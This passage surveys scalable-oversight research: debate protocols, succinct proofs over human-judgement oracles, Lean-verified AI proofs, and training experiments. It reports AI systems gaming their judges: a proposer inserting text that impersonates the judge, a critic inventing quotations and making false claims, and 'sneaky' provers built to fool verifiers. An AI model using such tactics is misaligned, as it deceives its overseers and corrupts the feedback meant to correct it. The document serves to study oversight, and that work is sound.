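These methods make a single error easy to find by spreading it over many places. Suppose a record contains a million true-or-false values, and a dishonest prover has changed one of them. A checker who looks at one random entry has a one-in-a-million chance of noticing. The rules can instead require the prover to encode the record as a polynomial of degree below a million that passes through all the values. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at fewer than a million points. Arithmetic modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 has about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ points, so the true and false polynomials have less than a one-in-two-trillion chance of agreeing at a random one.

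To use such a point, the checker must be able to calculate what each step gives for numbers other than 0 (false) and 1 (true). This is easy for logical steps. "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). Both formulas give the usual answers for 0 and 1, and they also work for other numbers. For *x* = 5 and *y* = 7, they give 35 and −23.

A human-judgement query has no such formula. A computer stores the text of a study as a string of 0s and 1s, and a person can read that text and say whether the study has a clear flaw. But the check would need an answer about a string with entries such as 5 and 7, which does not correspond to any text that a person could read.

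A proof method *relativises* if it still works when the judge and the AI systems can all question the same black box (an oracle). The 2018 debate theorem relativises because the judge evaluates the formula only once, after the debaters have filled in its variables. If the formula contains a question for a person, the judge asks it, and the rest of the game stays the same. The proof of IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because the judge would have to ask the oracle about points such as 5 and 7, and the oracle is defined only on 0s and 1s. Reaching PSPACE therefore takes one prover if the whole computation is explicit, but two competing debaters if part of it is a black box.

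*How to Avoid Debate* quotes a general rule that the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute drew from this: to be relevant to AI safety, "an interactive proof result must relativize". People can answer questions, but nobody can write a person down as a circuit and evaluate it at artificial points.

The rule is only a heuristic. A method that exploited some known structure in human judgement would be a welcome exception. A protocol that relativises can still fail, because the oracle represents what people can judge, not what the debaters can work out. For example, the 2018 theorem relativises, but obfuscated arguments can defeat debaters with limited computing power.

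An AI model that predicts human answers consists of explicit code. A succinct proof could therefore show that the model predicted "no flaw" for a given study in the caffeine review, but not that a person would agree.

### Two black boxes that differ in one answer

A cleverer encoding cannot solve the problem in general. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved this for the random oracle model, in which the black box gives a random but fixed answer to every possible query. For any number of steps *t*, there are *t*-step computations for which the checker has to make on the order of *t* queries to the black box. This holds even if the checker can question the prover over many rounds, the proof is much longer than the computation, and a dishonest prover has limited computing power.

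Suppose a computation sends the oracle a million yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. If two oracles differ in their answer to just one of these questions, picked at random, the correct output is "odd" for one oracle and "even" for the other.

An honest prover with the first oracle can give a convincing proof of "odd". A dishonest prover with the second oracle can give the same proof by following the honest prover's procedure and reversing the one answer that differs. This takes no more queries than the honest proof, so limiting the prover's computing power does not prevent it.

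The checker can tell the two cases apart only by asking the question to which the oracles give different answers. With 1,000 queries, it has a 0.1% chance of asking it. To accept at least two thirds of true claims and at most one third of false ones, it needs about 333,000 queries.

In doubly-efficient debate, by contrast, one query is enough, because the opponent can point to the false answer.

Barbara and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the length of proofs. Suppose the claim is that some plan of *t* bits would pass a test that depends on the oracle. In general, no proof much shorter than *t* bits can establish this, even if the checker makes far more than *t* queries. There are 2^*t* possible plans, and too few short proofs to direct the checker to the relevant answers for all of them.

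Succinct proofs exist for some other kinds of black box, such as those that sign their answers cryptographically so that a prover can show it did not invent them. People could sign their answers too, but the prover would then need a signed answer from a person for each of the million questions.

### Computations that survive some wrong answers

The impossibility argument relies on two conditions: one answer can change while all the others stay the same, and that change reverses the result. *How to Avoid Debate* gives one protocol for oracles that don't meet the first condition and another for computations that don't meet the second.

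A computation is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a share ε of the oracle's answers are wrong, whichever ones they are. A single prover can then convince a checker as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation and records every question and answer. It sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which prevents it from changing the record later.
2. It gives a succinct proof that a record with this fingerprint leads to the claimed output. This proof takes the recorded answers as given, so it involves no human judgement.
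3. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random and the prover reveals them. The checker puts those questions to people and compares the answers.

For ε = 5%, the checker asks 40 questions, whether the record has 2,000 entries or 2 billion. The output is correct if no more than 5% of the recorded answers are false. If more are false, all 40 answers checked will pass less than 13% of the time, compared with about 36% for 20 questions and below 1% for 90.

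A prover that could break the cryptography could get around these checks. *How to Avoid Debate* also gives a version that does not rely on cryptography. It takes about *d*/ε queries, up to logarithmic factors, where *d* is the number of successive stages at which questions depend on earlier answers.

Robustness at 5% is a demanding condition. In a review of 2,000 studies, the conclusion would have to stay the same whichever 100 decisions were wrong, even if they wrongly excluded the 100 largest trials. *How to Avoid Debate* defends the condition by pointing out that human judgement is fallible, which is also how Li and colleagues defended their limit on sensitivity. It also suggests making computations robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

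As with sensitivity, long chains of essential steps remain a problem even when a majority of judges decides each step. If a conclusion depends on each of *k* steps and the same number of people judge every step, a dishonest prover can overturn it by falsifying about half of the answers on one step, or 1/(2*k*) of all the answers. That share is 5% for ten steps and 0.05% for 1,000 steps, however many people judge each one. At ε = 0.05%, the checker would have to ask 4,000 questions, or four per step.

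*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that both the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have identified systematic human error as a weak point of debate. This protocol has the same weakness, because a record that repeats a mistake most reviewers share will pass the spot checks.

### Judgement as a polynomial

The other protocol allows the output to depend on every answer, but the oracle's answers must follow a polynomial of low degree. Two such polynomials cannot differ in just one place. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes all the answers. The checker picks a random point, learns the value of both polynomials there, and queries the oracle once to see whether the two values match.

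Suppose there are a million questions, the oracle has degree 100, and the checker chooses among 2¹²⁸ points. A false polynomial can match the true one at no more than 100 million of them, so the chance of missing the lie is at most about 3 × 10⁻³¹.

But the checker's one query is almost never a question that a person could answer. Suppose there are only two questions, numbered 0 and 1, and the answer to question 0 is "yes" (1) and the answer to question 1 is "no" (0). The simplest polynomial through these answers is 1 − *x*. At *x* = 5 its value is −4, but there is no question 5 for a person to consider.

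Someone with all the answers could calculate such values. *How to Avoid Debate* therefore proposes using the protocol with databases, which a standard method can convert into this form. Converting human judgement the same way would require a complete table of people's answers to every possible question, or a formula that reproduces them. The paper describes the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

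### One prover or two debaters

*How to Avoid Debate* argues for a single prover partly by criticising three assumptions behind debate: that the two AI systems have an incentive to oppose each other, that they are equally able, and that one of them is truthful. If neither system mentions a false step, the judge never looks at it.

The criticism about equal ability applies to prover-estimator debate but much less to doubly-efficient debate, where the honest side can beat a far stronger opponent. Doubly-efficient debate still needs one side to be honest, whereas in a single-prover protocol the checker can catch a dishonest system without help from an honest one.

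The protocol for ordinary human judgement excludes fragile computations and needs more human answers, 40 instead of one in the example. The checker must also have a description of the computation, even if running it would take too much computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* leaves open how to verify tasks that nobody can describe and which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

### Proofs that a computer can check in full

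Formal mathematics avoids these difficulties because none of its steps rests on human judgement. In Lean, each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a small program, the kernel, checks them all. This works without an opponent or random sampling, even when the proof is very long and every step matters.

As a result, mathematicians can know that a theorem is true before anyone understands why. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three AI-assisted results from November 2026, starting with the one people had digested best:

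- Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can develop a singularity in finite time with no outside force. They published a readable proof as well as a Lean version.
- Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. They first built an approximate solution numerically, then showed that an exact one lies close to it. Tao considered the strategy broadly clear but thought the written proof needed more work.
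- Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is enormous and exists only in Lean, and mathematicians were still trying to extract its strategy.

Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observed that AI now writes Lean code, and that researchers use it to claim a theorem before they have written an account people can follow.

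People can find out what such a proof establishes without reading it. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how this works for OpenAI's proof about the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices. A short, readable file defines the permitted programs, counts each addition, subtraction or multiplication as one operation, and states that the exponent is 9/4. A tool called Comparator checks that the proof establishes that statement using only Lean's three standard axioms.

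The proof behind this short statement is very large. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports an independent rebuild in which two separate checkers accepted all 95,910 declarations. A second checker is useful because a soundness bug can let a checker accept a false proof. Lean itself has had such a bug, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out.

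### Whether the statement says what people meant

A person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that two primes add up to the target with the requirement that their sum minus the target be zero. In Lean's arithmetic for natural numbers, subtraction stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 meet the new requirement for every even number from 6 onwards. The proof passed all six kernel checks, although the pair was wrong for 999,997 of the 999,998 targets that Karazoupis tested.

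Mismatches also occur when nobody intends to mislead. According to a passage from the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with accompanying Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra posed by 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the computer check does not cover the conjecture. The matrix multiplication proof has a smaller gap, because its formal version leaves out division, which the written theorem allows. Maier notes that this makes little difference to the exponent, but the check does not cover the full written statement.

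A correct formal statement does not guarantee that the written proof is correct either, because an AI system can change the argument while translating it into Lean. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean version of OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem in Lean still holds, but the check does not establish that the written argument is correct. The paper also proved that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. No program can therefore guarantee a faithful translation in every case.

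With a formal proof, people only have to read one statement and its definitions, however long the proof is. This is possible for matrix multiplication because a short file can define what counts as a program and how much computation it uses. But whether a legal clause means what its drafters intended is a matter of judgement, and anyone writing a formal version would have to settle that question before a computer could check anything.

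## What experiments show when models must give checkable arguments

A proof checker can accept a proof that no person understands, but when the judge is a person or a weaker model, the AI system has to write an argument that the judge can follow. This requirement may make the system's answers less accurate. It may also make them more accurate, because a model trained only to win a judge's approval can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Experiments since 2024 have measured both effects, almost always on questions with known answers.

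### The price of a readable solution

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI studied how models from the GPT-4 family solve grade-school math problems. They first trained a model only to reach correct final answers. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. As training went on, contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

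The researchers then alternated between training two models. A small *verifier* learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger *prover* earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. Each new round's verifier trained on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones. Over time, the prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier, and the errors became subtler.

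The contractors also found the helpful solutions easier to judge in later rounds, although the training had used only the small verifier's scores. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct. But they were less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful solutions and 80% for those of the model trained only for correctness.

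The method worked only with some sizes of verifier. Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power gave similar results. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything, or so similar to the prover that the prover can anticipate its mistakes, but they did not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

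Kirchner and colleagues also thought they might have overestimated the legibility tax, the accuracy lost by making solutions easier to check, because their prover used the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. Kim and Lee separated these tasks by training a *solver* only for correct answers and having a *translator* rewrite each solution for a weaker verifier while keeping the solver's final answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, a difference of about one problem. A single model trained for both goals, by a method similar to that of Kirchner and colleagues, was right 22.3% of the time.

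The tax was about 20 percentage points in one experiment and 35 in the other, and a second model removed almost all of it. However, Kim and Lee used much smaller models, and their single model could not reason before writing its proof, which they say may have caused part of the loss. They noticed that the translations became shorter and more structured but did not test whether people could check them more easily.

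In this experiment, a translation is faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer, even if it doesn't show how the solver found it. This is enough for grade-school mathematics, where every correct answer has a short justification. It would not help with a learned rule of thumb that has no short justification. Kirchner and colleagues mention face recognition as an example. People recognize faces easily but find it hard to explain in words why a face belongs to a particular person.

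### Training against a critic

Both of these methods need correct answers during training, whereas debate training uses only a judge's verdicts. In August 2026, Google DeepMind tested it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing the task properly.

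The proposer, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, wrote solutions to questions like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained during the experiment. It voted eight times on each solution, and the proposer's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the proposer model also played a critic, which wrote a short critique before the vote and received the remaining share. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the proposer got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly.

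Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. The proposer learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training without a critic and training on correct answers.

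The gain of two percentage points is small. The stability is more useful in practice, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Training with a critic was slower, however, because half of it went into the critic and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

The debate-trained model was only 2.6 points less accurate than the one trained on correct answers, a much smaller loss than the legibility tax. This does not show that models can be made legible with little loss of accuracy, because the DeepMind researchers did not ask people to check the solutions. They also told the judge to decide whether the final answer was correct, whatever the quality of the reasoning. If the critic finds a faulty step, the judge must still determine whether the answer is right anyway, which may require solving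 the problem. In doubly-efficient debate, by contrast, one faulty step is enough to decide the outcome.

The researchers also had the proposer write its solution as numbered steps of limited length, without a critic. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training and then fell rapidly, so the steps alone did not protect the judge. The researchers speculate that the formatting left the proposer less capacity for the mathematics.

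### A critic that misleads the judge

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions but received more reward whenever the judge rejected one, so as training went on it conceded less and less often that a solution was right. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques became much longer and it won almost every debate. The researchers restored the balance with limits of up to 150 words.

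In the runs with the weakened judge, which could not reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than 50 words, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question.

DeepMind's announcement, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, defends some of this. Developers would keep only the proposer's first answer after training, so the critic can argue like a defence lawyer, making the strongest case regardless of guilt. On this view, a dishonest critic does no harm as long as the proposer's answers improve. But the announcement acknowledges that the critic's tricks do not inspire confidence, and that a word limit may keep it from explaining a subtle error.

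The paper contrasts its results with a concurrent experiment that trained Qwen models on easier mathematics problems. The proposer also became more accurate in that experiment, but the judge became less reliable because the critic raised spurious objections to correct solutions. In one version, the critic learned to call a solution correct at first and then reject it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

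The proposer's accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse. A judge that rejects most correct solutions can still provide a useful training signal if it rejects incorrect ones even more often, because correct solutions then receive a higher average reward. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, the proposer has nothing to learn from.

An honest critic that can tell right solutions from wrong ones can still fail to convince the judge, even when the argument is only a page long. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes two tests in which the critic trained with the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately, but when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent.

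### How good the judge has to be

Elasky and colleagues at Palaestra Research did not train any of their models, which isolates the judge's role. In their tests on programs and visual puzzles, a critique helped only some pairs of models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added difficult mathematics problems. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 score, multiplied by 100, for four kinds of evidence. The first model in each pair proposes and criticises, and the second judges.

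| Task | Models | Solution only | Solution and its defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
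| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Elasky and colleagues compare full debate with letting the proposer defend its solution unopposed, and find that debate clearly helped five of the eight pairs. In mathematics, however, all three judges did worse with the unopposed defence than with the solution alone, so some of debate's advantage there comes from undoing this harm. Compared with the solution alone, full debate raised the score by 5 to 19 points for four pairs, made almost no difference for three and lowered it by 5 points for one.

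The choice of measure also affects how large the gains look. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them is right 60.8% of the time but has a macro-F1 score of only 37.8. A commenter suggested that macro-F1 could therefore favour debate simply because a critic makes the judge approve fewer solutions. In reply, the researchers reported that, for the five pairs that benefited, accuracy was 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points higher with full debate than with an unopposed defence. The stronger Qwen pair gained 15.5 points of macro-F1 in mathematics but only 2.5 points of accuracy. Other measures that correct for a judge's tendency to approve still favoured debate for all five pairs.

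Elasky and colleagues attribute the pattern to a capability threshold that varies by subject. Below it, a judge summarises the critique instead of checking it, and makes elementary arithmetic mistakes when it does check. For the code and puzzle tasks, they reviewed correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done some checking of its own. The three judges that benefited from debate had done so in 78–100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one.

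Judges above the threshold also depended heavily on the critic. The judge in the stronger Qwen pair had a recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) of 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. This gap overstates the critic's influence, because critics tend to be wrong about harder questions. With so few pairs, the threshold is a plausible hypothesis at best. The judge always came from the same developer as the debaters, and the models that did well on the puzzles were also the most capable ones.

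People may use debates differently from weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single advocate made no significant difference. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so accuracy after debate was not far above chance.

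Among model judges without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%, but the drop was not statistically significant. These judges already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain.

### The first attempt to train prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate splits a claim into subclaims, which none of these experiments do. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train that protocol from start to finish.

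The questions were multiple-choice and covered passages several thousand words long. The prover and estimator were Llama models with 1 billion parameters at first, and 3 billion and 8 billion in later runs. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human who answers the final subclaim. The estimator was updated in every training iteration to bring its probabilities closer to these answers. The prover was updated every fifth iteration, so it received about 20 updates in a run of 100 iterations.

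Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%, and the errors in its probabilities went up and down without a clear trend. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. The 8-billion-parameter run did no better, though its 120 iterations took four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory. In a published example from the 3-billion run, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to settle, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%.

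Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what reinforcement learning can achieve, and they say that scale alone does not explain it. Their data don't establish that explanation. In their abstract, they describe agents exploiting the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover barely changed, so it had not learned to exploit anything. They also list small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards as likely causes. The experiment included no arguments with deliberately hidden errors, so it could not test the protocol's main purpose.

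The theorem assumes that correct answers to the subclaims settle the original claim and that the estimator responds well to the prover. Neither assumption held in these runs, so the result doesn't count against the theorem. It is evidence about training, which matters because rules under which honesty would win are of no use if the models never learn to play by them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be at the centre of research on scalable oversight for this reason. The 2018 theorem concerns which answers a debate can certify, so it doesn't show that a person could supervise models that solve problems in PSPACE.

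DeepMind's critic had a different problem. It learned what the rules rewarded, which was getting solutions rejected whether or not they were wrong. More training or a better learning algorithm would probably make this worse, so the fix has to come from the rules or the judge, as with the word limit. The failures that Elasky and colleagues found involve no training, and a judge that doesn't check critiques would undermine any protocol that relies on critiques.

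### Questions without an answer key

All of these studies score accuracy against known answers, which can be unreliable. Elasky and colleagues abandoned several sets of problems because machine-generated labels were often wrong. Arcadia Alignment, in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, explains that researchers start with verifiable tasks because if debate training doesn't help there, it almost certainly won't help on less clear-cut tasks. But success on verifiable tasks does not imply success elsewhere.

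The need for known answers also limits which questions the experiments can include. A competition problem has a solution that fits on a few pages, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. Such questions are the most likely to have short, checkable arguments, so the loss of accuracy measured on them probably understates the loss on questions without such arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) uses claims about COVID-19 and climate change that are publicly contested, but these too have accepted answers.

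No published experiment appears to have shown that training models through debate on questions without known answers improves their answers. Carro and colleagues cite their earlier 2025 study, which used subjective questions and found that judges can favour whichever debater speaks second. Without correct answers, such a study can reveal this kind of bias but cannot measure accuracy. DeepMind says debate is most needed for summarising long or complex material, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. It considers whether its results carry over to these tasks the most critical open question.

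DeepMind's announcement suggests a partial substitute for an answer key on tasks that lack one. Researchers could train a small model with a weak judge, then have a much stronger model that took no part in the training grade the results. This would expose tricks that work only on the weak judge. But if both judges prefer a confident tone or a familiar style of argument, the stronger one would count the same trick as an improvement.

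## Empirical questions

Many questions without an answer key are empirical, meaning that observation decides them. Whether a debate can settle one depends on where the evidence is. It may be in published studies that a debater can quote, or spread over the thousands of cases from which a doctor or an AI model has learned. Sometimes nobody has yet made the observation needed to decide the question.

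### Evidence that debaters can quote

Published evidence fits all four restrictions fairly well. As in the caffeine review, a debater can write out its decision on every study, so that the judge has to read only one passage. An honest opponent can go through the same studies with about the same effort. If a large majority of the studies support the conclusion, the conclusion has low sensitivity, although the judge can still miss a mistake that all the studies share. A tight length limit is more of a problem, because 250 characters leave little room to quote a study's methods.

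Rahman and colleagues tested debate on evidence of this type, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The 68 judges lived in the United States, and half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of them.

Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In others, a single copy acted as a *consultant*, arguing for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. The judges could ask questions, and the AI systems could cite reference sources. There were 448 sessions of each type. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements before and after each session type.

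| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Debate finished 10 points ahead overall, or about 8 after adjusting for the different starting points. Most of this lead came from mainstream judges, because a wrong adviser often talked them out of a correct answer. Among sceptical judges, the difference was not statistically significant. In the conference version of the study by Rahman and colleagues, which adds claims about climate change, debate's lead was 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

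The judges remained overconfident after both procedures. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. A judge who always reported 50% confidence would have scored 0.25.

Debate's lead also depends on how often the adviser is wrong. In the study, judges chose the right answer about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. An adviser that was right in more than about 70% of cases would therefore have matched debate, if judges reacted to it in the same way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that earlier experiments comparing debate with a single adviser also assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation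 bias* (2025) describes an alternative, open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend.

Open consultancy is closer to how people use a chatbot, and a capable model would usually choose the right answer on claims like these. The case for debate is stronger when nobody knows how often the adviser is right, or when the adviser might have a reason to mislead. The researchers supplied the sources, so their experiment did not test whether debaters would find the relevant studies themselves.

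### Knowledge learned from many examples

Barnes and Christiano worked from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step (as in logic or calculation) or by learning from data and generalising. Debate checks step-by-step reasoning. According to a reply in the comments on their post, debate probably works less well for knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data.

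Medicine is one place to test the claim that experts can justifiably believe more than they can write out for a layperson. Suppose a skin specialist looks at a photograph of a mole and is 90% sure it is cancerous. The specialist can point to its ragged edge and uneven colour, but many harmless moles have both. The specialist's confidence comes mainly from having seen thousands of moles and later learned their biopsy results.

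A full trace of a specialist's judgement about a new mole would have to include the thousands of past cases behind it and a rule for comparing the mole with them, but the specialist cannot state that rule. A cap on the trace's length makes this even harder. An honest debater with the specialist's knowledge might be right about the mole but unsure about a subclaim such as "an edge this ragged doubles the risk", so it could lose the debate. The limit on sensitivity is easier to meet, because a judgement based on thousands of cases rarely depends on any one of them. But the debaters must agree in advance on how the cases combine into a conclusion, and nobody can write that rule down.

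A debater could invent a step-by-step argument that was not its real reason. Barnes and Christiano point out that honest debaters may have to do this too, since they must either justify their intuitions or argue without them. So a judge can't catch a dishonest debater just by noticing that its argument differs from how it reached its belief.

A layperson can, however, check a short argument based on the specialist's track record. Suppose the records show that biopsies found cancer in 450 of the last 500 moles about which the specialist was equally sure, and the layperson wants to confirm that the true number is at least 400. If it is lower, at least 51 of the 450 recorded successes must be false, which gives a sensitivity of 450/51, or about 8.8. Looking up 39 randomly chosen successes would expose a false one 99% of the time. The layperson can therefore have good reason to trust the diagnosis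 without understanding it. Barnes and Christiano's claim holds for arguments that explain the diagnosis, but an argument about the specialist's reliability can be short and stable.

A track record is less useful in a debate. If one copy of a model argues that a mole is cancerous and another copy argues that it is harmless, both have the same record, so it gives the judge no reason to prefer either. The judge would need to know which answer the model gives when nobody assigns it a side. A track record is also informative only if the new case resembles the old ones, and a deceptive system could be accurate whenever its answers seemed likely to be checked.

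On some questions, people have no track record by which to judge a model's answers. Christiano (2020), in *Inaccessible Information*, imagines a model that predicts what Alice will say next. People can compare its predictions with what she says. The model may make them using a detailed representation of what Alice is thinking, but people have no direct way to check an answer to "What is Alice thinking?"

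### Having people judge the hypothesis

The main proposal for supervising this kind of knowledge is *imitative generalisation*, which Christiano originally called "learning the prior". Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains it with photographs of dogs. Every husky in a labelled collection stands on snow, but some huskies in a new, unlabelled collection stand on grass. A model trained on the first collection might learn that a photograph with a white lower half shows a husky. This rule fits the labels as well as a description of the dog does, but it misses the huskies on grass.

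People would reject the snow rule if they saw it written down. The proposal therefore makes the hypothesis explicit:

1. A search procedure proposes a text *z* with instructions for labelling the photographs, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf".
2. People say how plausible different instructions are, and a model learns to predict their ratings.
3. People look at a photograph *x* and say how likely a label *y* would be if the instructions were correct. A second model learns to predict these answers.
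4. The search looks for the text with the highest score, log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*), where the sum runs over the labelled photographs.
5. People use the winning instructions to label a sample of the new photographs, and a model learns to label the rest in the same way.

The first term of the score measures how plausible people find the instructions, and the second measures how well the instructions predict the labels. If the scheme worked, the final model would answer roughly as people would if they had learned from all the data themselves. The models would only have to imitate people on examples like those in their training, while people would decide how to apply lessons from the old data to new cases. In the skin specialist example, *z* could be a mole guide that people find plausible and that predicts past biopsy results. A layperson could then use it to judge a new mole.

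The text that people find more plausible does not always score higher. Suppose they consider the description of the dog 1,000 times as plausible as the snow rule, which gives the description a lead of 6.9 in natural logarithms. But snow may be easier to recognise than a breed. If people give the correct label a probability of 99% under the snow rule and 90% under the description, each photograph reduces the lead by about 0.095, and the snow rule is ahead after 73 photographs. A better text would say that huskies look like wolves and that those in this collection happen to be on snow, but the search would have to find it.

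Finding such a text is one of the main obstacles. Developers train a neural network by repeatedly calculating which small changes to its numerical weights will help, but they have no comparable method for long texts. Barnes suggests having people propose hypotheses and training a model to imitate how they do it.

Language may also be a poor way to convey what a model knows. Barnes gives the example of a blind person who has to label the photographs. With written instructions alone, this person would have to calculate where the edges are in each image, pixel by pixel. A neural network with notes such as "this part detects floppy ears" would be much easier to use, so *z* could consist of a network and its notes.

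But the notes could be wrong. Labelling the snow detector as a husky detector would fit the original photographs equally well. People would have to notice that the supposed husky detector responds to snow and ignores ears, tail and coat. They might manage this for dogs, but Barnes says it is much less clear how to help people understand instructions about how proteins fold.

A text that contained everything a model had learned could also be too long to read. Barnes hopes debate could help by having the AI systems point people to the parts that matter. But the debaters would then need to argue from those parts to the answer, and the limits on checkable arguments would apply to their argument.

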